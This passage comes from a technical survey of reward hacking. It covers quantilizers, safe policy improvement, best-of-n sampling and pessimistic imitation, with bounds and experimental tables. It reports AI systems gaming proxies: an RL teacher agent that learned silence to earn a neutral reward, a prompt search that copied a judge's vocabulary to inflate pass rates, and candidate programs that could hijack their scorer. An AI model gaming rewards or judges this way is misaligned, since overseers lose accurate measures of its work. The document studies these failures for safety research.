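| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the baseline on every task. Adding the occupancy penalty did better than the baseline on every task, and in traffic and glucose control it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, where the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, that figure was only 11%. The KL penalty on actions improved results in traffic, but made almost no difference in the pandemic task and made glucose control slightly worse.

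These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that nobody could choose it that way in practice. They instead maximize the worst case over all true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy, which leads to the bound

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

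With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.5, the newer bound guarantees a true gain of 0.38, compared with 0.33 from Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem. Both bounds are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²). The newer bound therefore guarantees larger gains but doesn't certify any additional policies as improvements.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, their method had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and similar true rewards. The earlier method's policies sometimes went to places the baseline never visits, partly because the network that estimates the ratios had too little training, and more training reduced this. The worst-case returns exclude runs that visit such places, although the theory does not bound the harm there. Liu and colleagues separately report how much time the policies spent in those places.

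### Imitating only the best recorded actions

*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) comes close to being both a quantilizer and an SPI method. It estimates the long-term value of each recorded action, discards those valued below a chosen quantile of the baseline's actions in the same state, and trains a policy to imitate the rest. Keeping the top fraction q gives a density ratio of at most 1/q in each state, apart from imitation errors. Carey instead filtered whole demonstrations, so a poor move in a good game stayed in the data.

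The method has an improvement guarantee of its own. With high probability,

(1 − γ) × gain in return ≥ estimated gain − 2 × [ √(ε_Q / q) + ε_π Q_max / q + (γ A_max / (1 − γ)) × (1 − q + ε_π) ]

where ε_Q is the mean squared error of the value estimates under the baseline, and ε_π is the imitation error when only a fraction q of the data remains. Q_max is the highest value of any action, and A_max is the most that any action can improve on the baseline's average in its state.

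The term √(ε_Q / q) is the quantilizer's bound applied to squared estimation error, which is never negative. The last term accounts for the new policy reaching different states, and it is usually far too large. With q = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is at least 178 times A_max, while the estimated gain can't exceed A_max if the estimates are accurate. At this q, the guarantee can be positive only if γ is below about 0.36, which gives future rewards little weight. Brandfonbrener and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is probably much too pessimistic about this effect.

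On standard recorded datasets for simulated robots, the method scored 50.6 on a running task and 62.8 on a hopping task, compared with 41.9 and 49.9, respectively, for plain imitation. Both the guarantee and these scores concern measured reward. For a single decision, however, a designer can use the ratio cap to convert a certified gain into a bound on true gain by subtracting (1/q − 1) × k.

### When the data record some of the harm

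Some datasets record a cost alongside the reward, such as collisions in driving data. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses both to train a policy against two value estimators, one for reward and one for cost. Each estimator has to fit the data but concentrates on cases where the new policy does worse than a reference policy. The paper proves that the learned policy's return is at least as high as the reference policy's and its cost is no higher, up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N recorded steps.

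The guarantee requires the data to cover the policy the algorithm is compared against. Wei and colleagues measure coverage by the root mean square of the density ratio between that policy's occupancy measure and the data, which equals √(1 + χ²). Earlier methods for this problem needed coverage of every possible policy, which would mean collecting data from every dangerous state and action, something a safety-minded organisation tries to avoid. In a small test problem with a cost limit of 0.1, the method found safe improvements even when the policy that generated the data broke the limit.

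A designer can combine such a certificate with a ratio cap. Let k_u be the baseline's average hidden cost from harms that the recorded cost leaves out. By the same derivation as before,

true gain ≥ proxy gain − increase in recorded cost − (1/q − 1) × k_u

Suppose the baseline's average hidden cost is 0.1 and the recorded cost accounts for 0.08 of it, leaving 0.02 unrecorded. A policy with q = 0.1, a proxy gain of 0.53 and no increase in recorded cost then has a true gain of at least 0.53 − 9 × 0.02, or 0.35. Without the cost data, the bound would be 0.53 − 9 × 0.1, or −0.37. The designer still has to justify the 0.02 figure without any record of those harms.

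## Do the guarantees hold when an optimizer searches for flaws in the proxy?

Both guarantees are worst-case results, so each proof must allow for an adversary. This adversary can exploit errors in the proxy in the quantilizer proof, but only the limits of the data in the safe policy improvement (SPI) proof.

### What each adversary controls

The quantilizer's cost bound holds even if an adversary sets the hidden costs after studying the base distribution, the proxy and q, as long as the average cost under the base distribution is at most k. The bound therefore holds whether the proxy's errors are scattered at random or occur exactly where its scores are highest.

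The guarantee holds only if the adversary assigns the hidden costs before the quantilizer makes its random draw. If the adversary could predict which of the thousand plans a 0.1-quantilizer would pick, it could give that plan a hidden cost of 100. This would add only 0.1 to the baseline's average cost, but the quantilizer would lose 100 every time instead of 1 on average.

The limit k also has to hold for the costs the adversary chooses. Suppose fraudsters study a bank's quantilizer and find an action that it takes 1% of the time and the baseline takes 0.1% of the time. They make that action cost the bank 1,000. The baseline's average hidden cost rises by 1 and the quantilizer's by 10. The 1/q bound still holds, but any k the bank estimated from last year's records is now too low.

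In SPI, the adversary chooses the environment, within the margins of error that the data allow. Laroche and colleagues apply these margins to average rewards as well as transition probabilities. The margins account for sampling error, but not for an accurately measured reward that leaves out something important.

| | Quantilizer | Safe policy improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary chooses | The hidden cost of every action | The rewards and transition probabilities |
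| Restriction | Average hidden cost of at most k under the baseline | Values close to the recorded ones |
| Effect of more data | None | The adversary has less room |
| What would break the guarantee | Predicting the random draw or changing the base distribution | Tampering with the data |

### A certified gain with a true value of −90

On the thousand plans, SPIBB copies the baseline when it has few records and switches to the exploit when it has many. With a count threshold of 50, it copies the baseline after 10,000 recorded choices, or about 10 per plan. After 100,000, or about 100 per plan, it picks the exploit every time, for a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −90.

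SPIBB's own theorem gives no useful guarantee here, because with δ = 0.05 its slack is about 17, even after taking the apparent gain into account, while the scores run only from 0 to 10. Testing the exploit's average score directly gives a much tighter bound. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all thousand plans at once, shows with 95% confidence that the exploit's average score exceeds the baseline's by at least 7. If we know that a plan always gets the same score, a single record is enough to establish the full gain of 9.49. Either guarantee would be correct about the scores, but the organisation would still lose 90 on every decision.

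A defender of SPIBB could reply that it only favours actions that the baseline has already taken many times. Here the exploit had already happened about 100 times, at a hidden cost of 100 each time, so the organisation had many chances to notice it. Before deploying a new policy, reviewers could look at the 50 or more recorded cases of each action that SPIBB has made more likely. A quantilizer doesn't allow this check, since it may choose a plan that nobody has seen before. However, the review will miss harms that take years to appear, and it won't help if the reviewers judge each case by the same score that misled the algorithm.

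### Corrupt rewards in a gridworld

Randomizing to defeat an adversary is a standard technique in computer science. Some sorting programs are fast on most lists but very slow on a few, so they shuffle the list first to stop anyone from deliberately giving them an order that is slow to sort. In 2017, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* used this comparison to explain why a quantilizer should cope better with faulty rewards.

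The paper first proves that some assumption about the faults is necessary. If the observed reward can differ from the true reward in any way, every possible true reward function has a reversed version that produces the same observations. An agent that does well under one does badly under the other, so no agent can reduce its worst-case loss below half of the maximum.

The paper then assumes that high true rewards are plentiful and that only a limited number of states are corrupt, though an adversary may choose which ones. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the quantilizer's long-run average reward is at most about 0.06 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reward maximizer can lose almost all of the possible reward, and so can an agent that knows rewards may be corrupt and tries to infer the true ones from its observations.

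The experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Q-learning is a standard method that maximizes observed reward, and softmax is a version that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs, with standard deviations for the quantilizers.

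| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, cut-off 0.2 | Quantilizer, cut-off 0.5 | Quantilizer, cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.35 | 0.13 ± 0.27 | 0.05 ± 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.43 | 0.62 ± 0.42 | 0.50 ± 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 ± 0.35 | 0.67 ± 0.39 | 0.77 ± 0.32 |

The quantilizers did better on average in every case, but their results varied widely. An agent that is equally likely to settle on any of four goal tiles or the corrupt tile earns 0.9 in 80% of runs and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.72 and its standard deviation is 0.36, close to the figures in the last row.

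The theorem's recommended cut-off is 0.8 when one tile in 25 is corrupt. With a single goal tile, that cut-off gave an average true reward of 0.05, whereas choosing evenly between the goal tile and the corrupt tile would have given 0.45. The theorem assumes that high rewards are plentiful, which here means at least five tiles with a true reward of 0.8 or more, and none of the three grids has that many.

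Whether randomness protects an agent depends on what the agent randomizes over. The paper gives an example in which one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. With 100 actions, a random action leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time. The paper's quantilizer picks randomly between the two states instead, so it goes to each one half the time. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over the 100 actions would do no better than softmax.

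Better data can remove the need to randomize. An agent might be able to learn about a state's reward from other states, for example by asking someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. If at most two states give false reports, a majority vote among reports from five different states identifies the true reward.

### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n draws, also caps density ratios. The chance that action a appears at least once among the draws is at most n × D(a), so

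expected hidden cost of best-of-n ≤ n × expected hidden cost of the base distribution

This is Taylor's bound with n in place of 1/q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact density ratio, which is n × u^(n−1) for an action that scores higher than a fraction u of the base distribution. The ratio rises to n for the highest-scoring action.

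A quantilizer gets slightly higher scores than best-of-n with the same cap. With a cap of 10, a 0.1-quantilizer picks an action at the 95th percentile on average, and best-of-10 picks one at the 91st. Best-of-n is simpler to run, though.

For the thousand plans, best-of-n gives:

| n | Chance of picking the exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.41 |
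| 2 | 0.2% | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.85 | −7.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.69 | −56.5 |

In the table, the proxy score rises with n, but the true value peaks at n = 2 and then collapses. This happens even though best-of-n doesn't specifically target the exploit, because a larger sample is more likely to contain it and best-of-n always picks it when it's there.

True value may not follow this pattern. Wahi points out that a proxy that overstates the value of every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n does no harm no matter how large n is. According to Khalaf and colleagues, true reward may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

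Their theorem is that the curve never turns more than once, but this also requires true reward itself to turn at most once as the proxy score increases. Suppose true reward is high in the bottom half of the proxy ranking, low from there to the top 0.1%, high again up to the top ten-millionth, and low above that. As n grows, the average true reward falls, recovers and falls again. A designer who stops at the first peak may therefore miss a better one, and a designer who sees the average improve can't assume that its lowest point has passed.

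### Experiments with learned scores

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed best-of-n with a reward model that has a mean squared error of ε² under the base distribution. Their bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good policy has two terms. The first shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second is proportional to √(n × ε²) and grows with n, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates.

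The growing term comes from applying the cap on density ratios to squared error, as in the guarantee for quantile filtered imitation. With a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the possible loss is 0.1 at n = 100 and about 0.9 at n = 8,192. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss grows at about this rate.

They tested best-of-8,192 on a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, with four reward models of different sizes. They also tested a method that weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives zero weight to responses below the threshold. The method caps the density ratio at a level the designer sets separately from n. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the base model.

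| Reward model | School maths, best-of-n | School maths, capped method | Maths and chemistry, best-of-n | Maths and chemistry, capped method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 |

With the weakest reward model, thousands of extra samples made the answers worse than the base model's. With the two strongest, selecting from many samples helped a lot, and the cap made little difference on school maths. Many of the differences between the methods are within the margin of error, and the capped method used its best setting for each task.

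Khalaf and colleagues set up a case where they knew exactly where the proxy was wrong. They took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true score, except at the top, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Even when only the top 5% were affected, a softer selection rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

In a second test, they trained small reward models on judgements from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. In some runs, the true score rose and then fell as n increased. In others, the proxy was misleading from the start, so it was best not to select at all. Their method for finding the best n needs a sample of true scores, so it works only where designers can obtain some, perhaps from a slower and better judge.

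Developers often put a safety filter before the reward model, which gives the search two proxies to exploit. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) drew 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts, discarded those that a safety model rejected, and kept the remaining response with the highest reward. A separate classifier then judged whether that response was unsafe.

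| | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| n = 1 | 9.1% |
| n = 256, first reward model | 13.4% |
| n = 256, second reward model | 6.8% |

The two reward models ranked the same set of responses. In 1.6% of cases at n = 256, no safe response passed the filter with either model. The rest of the difference came from cases where an unsafe response outscored every safe one, which happened 11.7% of the time with the first model and 5.3% with the second.

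The density-ratio bound is very loose in this experiment. At n = 256, it would allow the 9.1% rate to rise to 100%, but the actual rate rose by half with one reward model and fell by a quarter with the other. The bound must also hold for reward models that rank every unsafe response above every safe one, and neither of these did. Wachi and colleagues give an example of such a reward model. If one draw in 10,000 is an unsafe response that passes the filter, and these responses always outscore the safe ones, best-of-10,000 returns an unsafe response 63% of the time, even though both the filter and the reward model are almost perfect on average.

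Limiting the density ratio isn't always the safer choice either. Wachi and colleagues tested a method similar to the capped one. With the second reward model, it chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-n, because stronger selection on a good score also removes unsafe responses.

### Errors in a learned baseline

When the base distribution is a program trained to imitate trusted people, the program's mistakes are part of the baseline. Suppose the people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. Imitation training barely penalizes this error, because it typically minimizes log loss on the people's actual choices, and moving 0.1% of the probability to an action they never take raises the average loss by only 0.001. A 0.01-quantilizer can make an action up to 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution,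 so it could take the harmful action 10% of the time.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that even an ideal imitator has this problem. Their imitator is Bayesian, so it considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the data, and pick a simple event that has never happened.
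2. Construct a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then switches to maximizing the proxy.
3. Both hypotheses fit the existing data equally well, so the data can't rule out the second one.
4. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to describe, the second hypothesis has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives proxy-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. An optimizer that has to stay close to the imitator can adopt this behaviour with a KL divergence of roughly Δ bits, however safe the people being imitated are. More training data helps very slowly, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

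Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real system. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The language model Mixtral served as both the student and the baseline. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The 20-nat agent learned to say nothing when teaching. The student then often said nothing either, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of it. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to the agent's 89% of the time.

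A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to making a conversation 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so they conclude that the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model of that behaviour. They didn't measure how often such conversations occur.

A quantilizer with a moderate q is much less vulnerable. If it ranks whole plans, a q of 0.1 allows only 2.3 nats of KL divergence from the imitator. Suppose the harmful switch takes 20 bits to describe, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer would make the switch at most once in 100,000 times. The risk becomes serious when q is tiny, or when the system quantilizes at every step and the 1/q caps on the increase in probability multiply.

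Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It considers all the leading hypotheses about the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 2%, 0.5% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

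With high probability, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do, as long as the correct hypothesis is among those it started with. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a KL limit relative to the imitator is also a KL limit relative to the people. The same reasoning works for a quantilizer. If no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the pessimistic imitator, none is more than 1/q times as likely as under the people, so Taylor's bound applies to the people's own hidden cost. However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator or approximate it well.

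### Rare and enormous costs

Designers can underestimate k even when the base distribution is perfectly accurate. Suppose an exploit occurs once in a million baseline choices and has a hidden cost of a billion. The baseline's average hidden cost is 1,000, but a sample of 10,000 choices has a 99% chance of not including the exploit. Designers who checked every choice in such a sample would estimate the average hidden cost as zero. Taylor's bound would still be true, but they would calculate it as zero instead of 1,000/q.

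Demski and Garrabrant describe the designer's acceptable level of risk as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it up, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. With this exploit, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the chance of disaster per decision from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The system could easily make 500 decisions at the new setting without a disaster, and its record up to that point would look better than before.

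Ruling out such harms takes a great deal of evidence. As with Carey's demonstrations, a harm that never appears in n baseline choices could still have a true rate of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Keeping a quantilizer's chance of the harm below r per decision therefore requires

n ≥ 3 / (q × r)

With q = 0.01 and r at one in a million, someone would have to check 300 million choices.

For familiar activities, history may supply that many. If people have made ten billion similar decisions without a certain catastrophe, its rate is probably below 3 in ten billion, and a 0.01-quantilizer would then cause it fewer than 3 times in 100 million decisions. This assumes that the new system's circumstances resemble the old ones and that someone would have noticed the catastrophe if it had occurred.

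Designers can also limit the worst cost, for example by making the system's actions reversible or restricting what it can reach. If no action can cost more than M, and none of n checked choices is found to have a hidden cost, then k is at most about 3M/n. With 10,000 checked choices, this bound is 0.0003 if M is 1, but 300,000 if M is a billion.

### Search that changes the samples

The 1/q and n caps apply when candidates come from a fixed base distribution and earlier scores don't influence later draws. Many search methods don't meet these conditions. For example, a program might draw ten opening steps for a plan, keep the best, draw ten continuations of it, and so on for ten rounds. It makes 100 draws, but the overall cap is 10¹⁰ instead of 100 because the caps of 10 for each round multiply, as they do when a system quantilizes at every step. Wachi and colleagues exclude this kind of search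 from their theory. They suggest that it may amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but they have no results showing by how much.

The simplest remedy is to make all the draws independently and select once.

An optimizer can also change the generator itself. Wahi reports that an automatic search rewrote a language model's instructions to improve its scores from an automated judge. One revision raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system was meant to find defects, but the model's precision at finding them did not improve. Selecting cautiously among the revised model's outputs would not have helped, because the revision had already made the exploit common among them.

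For language models, a program can calculate how likely an output is under both the old and the new instructions, which makes it possible to restore a cap. Suppose the designer wants a limit of B. The program accepts an output from the new version with probability

B × (probability under the old version) / (probability under the new version)

or always, if this is more than 1. Whenever it rejects an output, it uses a fresh one from the old version instead. Accepted outputs are then at most B times as likely as before, and the replacements add at most one more multiple, so the overall cap is B + 1.

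Some candidates may cause harm while they are being scored, before the quantilizer chooses one. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any sufficiently large and rich search space will contain elements that implement adversarial strategies. Taylor's bound covers the harm these would do if chosen, but not the harm they do during scoring. Suppose one candidate in a million is a program that can take over the computer that scores it. A 0.1-quantilizer that draws 1,000 candidates would choose such a program at most once in 100,000 decisions, but would have to score one in about one of every 1,000 decisions. If scoring means running the program, the attack happens then, and the program can control which candidate is chosen.

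Scoring each candidate in isolation, and without running it where possible, reduces this risk, as does drawing fewer candidates. A 0.1-quantilizer needs only ten draws per decision, which in this example would cut the chance of exposure to one in 100,000, the same as the limit on the chance of choosing such a program.
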